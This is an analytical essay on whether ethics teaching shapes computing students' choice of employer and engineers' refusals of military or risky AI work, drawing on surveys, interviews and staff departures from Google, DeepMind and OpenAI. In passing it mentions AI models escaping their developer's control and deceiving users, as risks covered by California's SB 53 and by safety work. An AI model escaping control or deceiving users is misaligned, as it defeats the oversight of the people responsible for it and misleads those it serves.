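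From 2010 to 2020, 165 students took the course, and 65 of them answered the survey. The comparison group was 68 graduate students from the same department and period who had not taken it. Both groups ranked nine priorities by personal importance. The course's alumni ranked ethical behaviour first, while the comparison group ranked technical skill first. Alumni ranked interacting with the people their work might affect fourth, compared with sixth in the other group, and salary seventh, compared with fifth.

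The difference on salary is the most relevant to refusal, because an engineer who cares less about pay can more easily turn down a well-paid job. The course may have contributed to this difference, since the class discussed research suggesting that income above about $75,000 a year adds little to emotional well-being. But ranking salary seventh on a questionnaire doesn't require giving up any pay.

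Alumni ranked ethical behaviour first, but the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. The significant differences are not independent of each other, because ranking one priority higher means ranking another lower. When the groups instead rated how important it was to listen to people outside their field in order to act ethically, alumni averaged 8.62 out of 10 and the others 8.00, a fairly small difference.

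Mazzola and colleagues acknowledge that students who chose the course may already have had different values. The survey respondents were also self-selected. 40% of the alumni answered, compared with 21% of the comparison group, and those who found the course valuable may have been the most willing to reply. The researchers also had ties to the course, which Edwards co-founded and the other two had taken. Mazzola had answered the survey before joining the analysis.

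This problem is harder for AI safety programmes that cite their graduates' careers as evidence of success, because many students apply in order to enter the field. Suppose that 26 of the 65 students in Harvard's 2025 course, or 40%, later worked in AI safety, and that 35% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place did too. The course would then probably have added only about five percentage points, or three people.

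A programme that turns applicants away could publish career figures for both those it admitted and those it rejected. The comparison would be most convincing if the programme chose by lottery among about equally qualified applicants. The figures should also separate graduates who research safety at a company building advanced AI from those who declined to work for one, since a count of jobs "in AI safety" would include the first group as successes and might leave out the second.

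### How both findings can be true

Cech's two sets of results are compatible because one is about change in the average student and the other is about differences between engineers. For example, all students might start at her first-year average of 4.35 on the career questions. The average might then fall to 4.05 among the third who get public welfare training in their engineering classes, and to 3.81 among the rest. The overall average would then be 3.89, her third-year figure. Concern would have fallen in both groups, but a later survey would still find the trained engineers more concerned.

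The same averages could arise if training had no effect. Suppose that the third of students who later recall training begin at 4.55 and the others at 4.25, so the overall average is again 4.35. If both groups fall by 0.46, they end at 4.09 and 3.79, and the overall average is again 3.89. A survey after graduation would show almost the same gap as before, but the gap would have existed when the students arrived.

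The two sets of studies also measured different outcomes. An engineer may come to think that understanding technology's consequences does little for a career and still report a dangerous product, because a class taught them whom to tell. The samples differed too, since the cohort came from four colleges and started in 2003, while the national survey represented engineers across the United States.

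A planned survey may show how widespread the decline is. The survey, listed in the National Science Foundation's public archive, will follow engineering students at several California State University campuses through their degrees. These campuses mainly serve working-class students and students of colour, and the researchers intend to compare the results with those from wealthier universities. They will also ask how students see the presence of military contractors on campus. If concern falls at these campuses too, Cech's finding will seem less likely to be specific to her four colleges, but the survey won't show whether training could prevent the decline.

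To test whether training affects engineers' later conduct, researchers would have to measure students' concern on arrival, randomly assign some of them to training, and use university records to confirm who received it. Years later, they would ask both groups about specific events, including what problem they noticed, whom they told, and whether they declined any work. They should count everyone assigned to each group, even students who skipped the sessions, because leaving those students out would reintroduce selection bias.

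The study would also have to be large. If 10% of untrained engineers act on a concern and training raises that to 15%, researchers need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 40% respond, as in the survey of Virginia Tech alumni, researchers would have to enrol about 3,400 students. The Michigan course that Cech and Finelli piloted had 16 students, who had all chosen to take it.

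Several universities could reach that number together when they make an ethics class compulsory. They could choose at random which departments begin first and follow the students who graduate before the other departments start. They would need still more students, because people in the same department tend to resemble each other, but no student would have to volunteer.

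## How computing students choose employers

Most computing students first face an ethical choice that could lose them money around graduation, when they decide which employers to apply to and which offers to accept. Hypothetical questions in class carry no such risk. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about this choice. On average, respondents ranked ethics below every other consideration listed, including pay, and most had applied to at least one of the largest technology companies. But many had never said they would avoid such companies, so fewer may have acted against their principles than these results suggest.

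### How the survey worked

The researchers recruited respondents by emailing computing departments and instructors of fourth-year courses, and by posting on university forums on Reddit. Of the 129 respondents, 90 were in their fourth year or had recently graduated, 61 in Canada and 29 in the United States. The figures below cover only these 90, because they were the closest to a real job search.

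Before answering any ethical questions, respondents ranked six considerations in a job search, with space to add one of their own, and marked which of six large companies they had applied to. The researchers had described the survey as a study of students' job preferences, which gave respondents less reason to hide an application that might look bad.

The second part covered five practices: military work, exploitative working conditions, damage to the environment, invasion of privacy and harm to mental health. For each, respondents chose one of four statements. The first was that the practice did not concern them. Those with a "slight concern" would not apply to a team directly involved in the practice, and those with a "concern" would also avoid teams that might be involved indirectly. Both groups would still apply to other teams at the same company. Those with a "strong concern" would not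 apply to the company at all.

In the third part, the researchers showed respondents possible conflicts between their concerns and the companies they had applied to. For example, respondents who had applied to Amazon and were at least slightly concerned about military work read that Amazon provides cloud services to the US military. They then said whether they had known this, whether it changed their opinion of applying, and why.

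### What students ranked and what worried them

Pay had the best average rank (2.47), followed by professional development (3.22), work–life balance (3.30), location (3.46), workplace culture (4.10), and social and ethical concerns (5.09). Students in their first three years ranked ethics slightly higher, at 4.82, which is consistent with Cech's finding that concern falls during the degree, but they also ranked pay higher.

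A ranking shows which factors matter more to students, but not what work they would refuse. A student could rank pay first and ethics sixth and still refuse to build weapons at any salary.

Young people in general seem to have different priorities from computing students. According to eSchool News' *Despite concerns, Gen Z students are optimistic about AI* (2026), students considering a job ranked corporate social responsibility third, behind fair treatment of employees and work–life balance. When they chose the benefits that mattered most, salary came last. Computing students may well care more about money, but the questions also differed. The Gen Z survey listed salary separately from health benefits and time off, while Abdalla and colleagues combined salary, bonuses, health care and stock in a single item, which made that item likely to rank high.

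The five practices worried students to different degrees. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of students:

| Practice | No concern | Slight concern | Concern | Strong concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military work | 38 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 80 |
| Exploitative working conditions | 13 | 28 | 23 | 12 | 76 |
| Damage to the environment | 16 | 34 | 18 | 7 | 75 |
| Invasion of privacy | 16 | 26 | 15 | 16 | 73 |
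| Harm to mental health | 19 | 25 | 12 | 17 | 73 |

For each practice, most students were at least slightly concerned, but fewer than a quarter were concerned enough to rule out a whole company.

Respondents also chose the statement that best described most job-seeking computing graduates. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. The answers on mental health support this better than those on privacy. On mental health, 43% thought most graduates had no concern, but about three-quarters of respondents had at least a slight one. On privacy, only 1% chose "strong concern" for most graduates, although 22% had a strong concern themselves. This difference doesn't show that students underestimate their peers, because a student who knew that exactly 22% of graduates were strongly concerned should still say that most were not. Students who wrongly think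 they are alone in their concern may be less willing to object.

### How many acted against their views

Of the 90 students, 63 (70%) had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that most students with concerns still apply to companies whose actions they disagree with. They don't report how many did so, but their totals limit the range of possible numbers.

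For example, 59 students had at least a slight concern about the environment, and the researchers linked all five companies to environmental harm. Of the 90 students, 27 had applied to none of the five. Between 32 and 59 of the concerned students had therefore applied to at least one, depending on how many of those 27 shared the concern.

But most of these students had not contradicted themselves. A student with a slight concern about the environment who applied to work on Gmail, for example, did what they had said they would do. Only students with a strong concern had ruled out the whole company, at most 17 for any one practice. All 17 could have been among the 27 who stayed away, so the published totals can't show whether any student broke their own rule, though some probably did.

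One student wrote that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying for a job there but would be a factor in whether they accepted it.

Turning down an offer also costs far more than skipping an application. Suppose a student has a 1 in 50 chance of an offer that pays $40,000 a year more than their next best option. Skipping the application costs them $800 in first-year pay on average, while turning down the offer costs the full $40,000. Students who won't skip even an application seem unlikely to turn down an offer, but this survey didn't follow them to the offer stage.

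The survey also did not count students who avoided a company on ethical grounds. The 27 who applied to none of the five may have objected to them, wanted to live elsewhere or expected rejection. Recruitment probably matters as well. Only 6 of the 15 students from Queen's University had applied to one of the five, compared with 22 of the 27 from Toronto and Waterloo, where these companies recruit actively.

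When students with a possible conflict read about the companies' conduct, 55% said they were less likely to apply. That is a large response to a few lines of text, though Abdalla and colleagues write "only 55%". But saying so didn't commit students to anything, and many did not answer this part of the survey. At least 32 students should have seen the questions about the environment, but only 14 answered the one about whether they had known of the companies' conduct. Those who felt most uncomfortable may have stopped there.

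Lack of awareness explains only some of the applications. In 45 of 72 answers across the five practices, students said they had known about at least part of the conduct. Awareness was highest for harm to mental health and lowest for damage to the environment.

### The reasons students gave

Students could explain why they had chosen each level of concern. The most common kind of explanation, from 18% of respondents, showed moral disengagement, which means separating one's conduct from one's moral standards, for example by playing down the harm or making someone else responsible for it. One student said they felt protected by mass surveillance and had nothing to hide.

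Many other students pointed to the job market. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Canadian students more often described this kind of desperation, while Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress. One American wrote that whether they applied depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me".

Some students said that reading about a company's conduct did not change their minds. About a fifth of these students said pay and prestige outweighed their concerns. Another fifth wanted to do more research or know more about the role, and a further fifth thought such companies were impossible to avoid or made some other moral argument. Few students answered this part, so each fifth may be only a handful of people.

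Students often argued that if they turned down a job, someone else would take it. This is usually true of a junior position with hundreds of applicants, but it doesn't settle whether the student should take part. Some students said their decision depended on which team they would join. This is reasonable, since most employees of a large company never work on its military contracts, but a new graduate may have little say if the company later moves them to another team.

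Other students saw nothing that needed excusing, and a few, mostly Americans, said they would be proud to do military work. That is a moral view, and treating it as a failure of ethics teaching would assume that military work is wrong.

The survey did not ask about catastrophic risk, and its list of companies did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A student who refused to work for either because they feared losing control of AI would look the same in the results as one who had never thought about that risk. Engineers at an AI developer could just as easily use the reasons students gave. For example, an engineer who works on billing could say that someone else trains the models.

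### Why teaching may not carry over

Every respondent attended an institution that taught AI ethics in some form. Abdalla and colleagues checked the degree requirements of the institutions that about 83% of respondents attended. Of these institutions, 56% required a standalone course, and all but one of the rest required ethics modules. The survey can't show whether the courses worked because it had no comparison group without such teaching.

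The sample was also small and self-selected. The researchers note that people who answer surveys without being paid tend to be more socially engaged, so computing students in general may care less about these issues than the respondents did.

Abdalla and colleagues suggest that students worry about what their courses cover. Military work caused the least concern, and Fiesler and colleagues found no technology ethics syllabi that addressed it in their 2020 count. The suggestion may be right, but it is hard to establish from five practices, especially since some students approve of military work. Garrett and colleagues also found that AI ethics courses did cover autonomous weapons.

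The researchers also read ethics syllabi from the six institutions with the most respondents and found only one that presented students as having moral responsibilities in their future jobs. A student could therefore do well in most of these courses without considering where to work.

Employers may also teach students that ethics doesn't matter. For *Entering the Techlash*, Sarder and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 computing students who were about to graduate from the University of Colorado Boulder. They did not tell the students beforehand that the study was about ethics. None of the students thought that knowing about ethics would help them get a job, though most believed it would help them do the job better. One thought companies wanted people who do what they are told.

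Almost all of the 12 students said they would overlook most ethical problems for a high salary, and some seemed surprised by their own answer. One admitted that working at Facebook for $400,000 a year would be hypocritical, but planned to do it for only a couple of years and then retire.

Most students could also describe work they would refuse, such as building something that would directly cause a death. One had turned down a job at Tesla after an interview because of reports about how the company treated women and minorities, reasoning that an intern couldn't change anything. This is a single case, and the student objected to how the company treated its workers, not to what it built. But it shows that feeling powerless to change a company, which people often use as an excuse for taking a job, can also be a reason to turn one down.

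Universities, like employers, may give students the impression that ethics counts for little. Abdalla and colleagues cite interviews with eight computer science undergraduates at McGill University, who disagreed about how important ethics was but agreed that neither their education nor their job prospects rewarded it. Most of the Colorado students who had taken ethics modules found them cursory. Students have little reason to give up a salary for ethics if it gets one class at the end of term and doesn't help them in job interviews.

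*Left on their Own* draws on interviews in 2022 and 2023 with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university in the American Midwest. Most were deeply concerned about AI. They talked about misinformation, fake images, biased training data, lost privacy, energy use and military applications. The paper reports no fears of extinction or loss of control, but the researchers asked directly about ChatGPT and similar systems only in the second year, when they interviewed 25 of the 62.

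About half of the students had some idea how to report a concern within their university or company. But when the interviewer asked what they would do if a manager ignored them, most were unsure. One had never thought about such a situation, and another didn't know which federal department to contact and didn't care to find out. Two-thirds wanted more training. Only about 12% of the invited students took part, so the rest may be less interested in the subject.

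These gaps make the choice of employer more important. Working engineers often lack the power to fix a problem they notice, and a graduate who doesn't know how to object has even less. Graduates may have more control before signing a contract than at any time afterwards. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students*, Cech and Finelli planned to follow a group of such master's students into the workforce. Their results could show whether those who felt unprepared chose employers differently.

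Instructors could directly teach students how to choose an employer. AI Now Institute's *How To Interview A Tech Company* lists ten questions about ethics and equity that students can ask a potential employer. Students could research a company that is hiring, practise asking the questions, and decide in advance which answers would make them turn down an offer. The exercise wouldn't relieve financial pressure to accept a job, but it might make students who can choose between employers more aware of that choice.

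### Fear of AI and career plans

AI is already changing students' plans, mostly because they fear it will take their jobs. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that in October 2025, 42% of US bachelor's students had thought at least a fair amount about changing their major because of AI. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey with similar results. *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a survey of 710 early-career people, which also attributes the changes to fear of job losses.

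Computing students also worry about how AI will affect their careers. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 28 students rated their stress about AI and their career prospects from 1 to 7. Of these, 23 gave a rating of at least 4, but only 11 went above that midpoint. In interviews, two students were concerned about the ethics of using AI to develop itself, the closest any interviewee came to fearing a loss of control over AI.

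Many students take catastrophic risk from AI seriously when researchers ask about it directly. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) asked engineering students how important it was to consider "P(doom)", a common name for the probability that AI leads to disaster. Of the 862 who answered, 531 (62%) rated it 5 or higher. A high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a student expects a disaster to happen.

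*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports 273 responses to a survey in April 2024. About 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and about 45% worried that AI would harm their career plans. The report gives these results separately, so readers can't tell whether students who feared extinction planned different careers.

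When students described their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 answers were about job losses and 9 were about extinction. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement about extinction, but they may have held that view before they enrolled. The university's AI safety student group helped write the report, and students who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

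Individual cases show that fear of catastrophe can lead students into AI safety work or discourage them from working on AI. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that Alice Blair left MIT because she feared that AI would wipe out humanity, perhaps before she could graduate. She now works for the Center for AI Safety. *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, an essay whose author has a business interest in AI, describes high school students who had heard that AI might lead to extinction and didn't want to be part of that.

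Fear of an AI catastrophe can also lead students to AI companies. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reports that AI safety groups at about 20 American and European universities were teaching students machine learning and helping them find jobs at AI start-ups or nonprofits. One funder hoped such students would join top companies and push for change from within. Researchers studying whether this fear affects students' plans would therefore also need to ask which employers each student had ruled out because of it and which they had applied to because of it.

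## Engineers who refused projects or resigned

Engineers who refuse work usually say they did so because of something they learned on the job, such as who was buying their software. Whether they can refuse depends on their savings, visas and colleagues. They rarely mention university courses, though interviewers have seldom asked.

### What engineers do about a concern

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 115 software engineers who described ethical concerns about systems they had been asked to work on, and on interviews with 21 of them. The survey ran from May to August 2022. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and most lived in North America (68) or Europe (34). The researchers recruited them through social media, programming sites and ethics discussion channels, so the results can't show how common such concerns are.

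The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The paper lists no concerns about losing control of AI, but the survey closed three months before ChatGPT's release.

Many engineers began by suggesting a technical fix. One realised that rounding down GPS coordinates would wrongly deny some homeowners insurance, and proposed a "maybe" result for houses near the boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer worried that a facial recognition project would lead to surveillance. He argued that the team was too small for the harder task of identifying people, and persuaded managers to switch to checking whether two photos showed the same person.

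Engineers refused work in several ways. Some asked for a different project, and one company let anyone opt out of military work. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients, and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered. Another engineer, who was told to get around spam filters, deliberately built a poor version. This let the engineer keep the job without telling the employer about the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the duty in professional codes to report a danger.

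Interviewees repeatedly mentioned money. One could do without a salary because he had life insurance money from his father's death, and others had savings or parents who would take them in. People supporting a family felt they had less choice. Engineers who resign while on an H-1B visa, which ties a foreign worker's right to stay in the United States to a job, may have to find another employer quickly or leave the country.

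Senior engineers could get reassigned more easily. Colleagues could make it easier or harder to object. One engineer found like-minded people through the company directory and started a reading group, while another felt like an outcast. A friendly boss could also make it harder to object, and one interviewee found it easier to challenge a manager he knew only through remote work. Another said a company can ignore one engineer's ultimatum more easily than a large group's.

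None of the engineers quoted in the paper credits a course. One traced his objection to weapons work to his new Buddhist faith, and the engineer on the insurance project had lost belongings in a flood. This is weak evidence that teaching doesn't work, because people may not connect a habit of noticing problems with a class they took 17 years earlier. Cech's national survey found that engineers who remembered training were more likely to have acted.

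Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics teaching should do more to help engineers resolve problems, not just spot them. They suggest that courses cover career planning, negotiation and collective action. This is good advice for engineers like their respondents, who were recruited because they had already noticed a problem. But interviews with 40 developers for *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023) suggest that many don't realise how often they make ethical decisions, so courses still need to teach students to notice these decisions.

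### How many have left a job

Cech and Finelli cite a figure of 7% for engineers who left a job over an ethical dilemma. The figure comes from *Perspectives of Engineers on Ethical Dilemmas in the Workplace* (Bielefeldt and Canney, 2016) and is easy to misread because its denominator is only the 215 engineers who described a "least satisfying" job, meaning the one that gave them the least chance to help people. In *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), a British survey of technology workers, percentages also vary widely depending on who is counted.

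| Survey | People counted | Left over an ethical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bielefeldt and Canney | 215 who described a least satisfying job | 15 (7%) |
| Bielefeldt and Canney | All 504 respondents | 15 (3%) |
| Miller and Coldicutt | 287 who had seen a potentially harmful decision | 53 (18%) |
| Miller and Coldicutt | All 1,010 respondents | 53 (5%) |

Even the 3% may be too high for engineers in general, since many respondents came from service groups such as Engineers Without Borders. But more than half had graduated within the previous five years, so they had had little time to leave a job. Of the 15 who left, 13 found other engineering jobs. Fourteen of the 15 had also encountered ethical dilemmas in the job they found most satisfying, so they may notice more problems than other engineers do.

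Miller and Coldicutt report that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a potentially harmful decision. They don't say how many AI workers they surveyed, but the figure must be based on some of the 53 people who left. The harms ranged from inadequate safety testing to addictive products and job losses from automation.

More developers say they would object to a project than have left over one. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. They asked what the developers would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could be used to spy on citizens. 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Because the 26% includes both those who would refuse and those who would escalate, it doesn't show how many would still refuse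 after a manager had heard the complaint and insisted.

### Refusals over military and surveillance work

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Separately, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature the company needed to compete for sensitive military contracts.

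The protests worked, at least for a while. Google postponed the air gap, let the Maven contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But other contractors continued the work on Maven, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. The protesters' letter had appealed to Google's reputation and its motto, "Don't be evil", and most of the people who signed it kept their jobs. Most of those who resigned stayed anonymous, so there is no record of what they had studied.

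In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer in Microsoft's AI organisation, interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event to protest its sales to the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired her. She told colleagues that she had expected to work on products such as translation and accessibility tools, then learned that the military was using her organisation's technology. Aboussad graduated from Harvard, so she may have taken an embedded ethics module, but she attributed her protest to what she had learned at work.

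That September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. It acted after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, so it is hard to tell how much the staff protests contributed.

Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to prevent it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he arranged social support before a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and lobbied him there. Turner also tried to make signing harder within the company and proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. Google signed, and he left. He blames powerful people and institutions for abandoning their ethical promises under pressure.

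Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, through which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon announcement, using sick leave and holiday. In October she resigned from what she had once considered a dream company, and in her letter she urged colleagues to "stay human".

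Several other DeepMind employees had resigned or were about to, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The resignations drew attention to the contract, but Google had already signed it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the US Department of War had named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks. An engineer who wants to avoid such work therefore has fewer large employers to choose from than in 2018.

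Aboussad and Liguori objected mainly to their employers' customers. The engineers who refused to build the air gap turned down a specific task, which is closer to what ethics courses usually mean by refusal.

### Refusals over catastrophic risk

The best-known people to leave AI companies over catastrophic risk had been working to reduce it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept the shares.

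Kokotajlo had been a doctoral student in philosophy, which may have influenced him, but the reason he gave for leaving was the company's conduct.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned the next month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, another company developing advanced AI.

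In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. Six signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, create anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

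More departures followed in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week in February. In October, David Robinson left OpenAI's safety work, saying that the company was not showing "the level of care" that AI requires, according to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, a news item shared by LampLighter (2026). It is not yet clear how leaving affected him, whether it changed anything at OpenAI, or whether anything he studied contributed to his decision.

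People who object to military work can point to a signed contract, and ending the contract would meet their demand. Those who fear a catastrophe have to argue from test results and forecasts, and they may disagree about whether the company should add safeguards, slow down or stop. But some people have both concerns. Turner, for example, researched alignment and left over a military contract.

### Staying or leaving

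Many people who fear an AI catastrophe believe they can do more good by working on safety inside a company than by leaving. If the company will build the system anyway, someone has to test it, and a careless person may replace a careful one who quits. Employees can also see problems long before outsiders do. The engineer who changed the facial recognition project could not have changed it after resigning.

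The British survey gives this argument some support. Of the technology workers who reported a concern, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily, as did 93% of those working in AI. However, these were workers' own judgements in 2019, and their concerns may have been much easier to resolve than an objection to a company's decision to build more powerful models.

Safety staff may, however, have too little power to justify staying. Leike led a team but struggled to get computing power, and Turner reached senior managers but did not stop the contract. Safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is, which helps it recruit and sell. One person interviewed by Widder and colleagues thought an engineer could rise to a leadership position and then change the company, but would have to compromise heavily on the way.

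The point about replacement also applies to the good an engineer does by staying. Suppose a safety engineer would get three serious problems fixed in a year and a replacement would get two fixed. By staying, the engineer gets one additional problem fixed, not three. An engineer who argues that the company would build the system anyway should also ask whether the system would be almost as safe if they left.

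Leaving sometimes stops a project. A contractor in the same study heard that the client had cancelled the work after he resigned, and another engineer thought his project would fail without him because nobody else there had serious software skills. But when a third respondent turned down a contract, the company hired someone else, and he wished he had taken the contract and done the work badly.

Engineers who object to their company's work have a stronger case for staying when their job addresses the objection. An engineer who worries that a model will deceive its users can work on detecting deception. If the objection is to supplying an army, making the model more reliable does little to address it, since that may make the model more useful to the army. If an engineer thinks nobody should be building such systems yet, safety work helps only if it slows the company down or makes the system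 much less dangerous.

An engineer who stays could decide in advance what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model that failed a particular test. Otherwise each compromise can make the next one easier, especially while the company's shares are rising.

### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

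The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These incidents include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, similar to the one requested in the 2024 letter.

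A safety researcher with alarming test results is therefore in a better position than Kokotajlo was. But SB 53 does not protect someone who takes those results to a newspaper, and it probably does not cover a billing engineer who comes across them. The law would also do little for most people who object to military work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

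California's SB 53 protects workers who report concerns but doesn't extend that protection to refusing work. An older California law forbids employers from punishing workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but developing a dangerous model may be legal. An engineer who refuses legal work on ethical grounds can usually be fired for it, and one who resigns gives up the job these laws are meant to protect.

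Federal law protects whistleblowers in particular areas, such as securities fraud, but has no general protection for people who report dangerous AI. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect people who report serious dangers even if the company has broken no law. Neither chamber had voted on it by the end of 2025.

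### Refusals that nobody reports

Public cases are a poor sample of refusals because most refusals give journalists nothing to report. In the study by Widder and colleagues, engineers who planned their careers around their ethical views most often did so by turning down a job, dropping out of the interviews or ignoring the advertisement. Rob Howard, a software developer who runs an AI education company, said in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that many organisations will move people off a project if they ask. An engineer reassigned this way has little reason to tell anyone else.

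Research based on public records has the same problem. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) analysed 150 documented collective actions by technology workers, so it leaves out people who acted alone. Yet 53 people in the British sample had left a company, more than the dozen or so who resigned over Maven.

The people who become known also tend to have worked for famous companies, and some were in a position to take a large risk. Others have good reasons to keep quiet. Wolman (2026) reports in the Hebrew-language ynet article *Google Deepens Its Ties with the Military, and Its AI Researchers Leave in Protest* that some DeepMind employees feared criticism would damage their careers. Before OpenAI changed its policy in 2024, a former employee who spoke out could have lost a lot of money.

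It is hard to judge the influence of coursework from famous cases, because reporters ask people who resign about their employer and seldom about what they learned at university. If a class affects career decisions, it may do so much earlier, when a student decides not to apply to a company. Abdalla and colleagues did not count those decisions.
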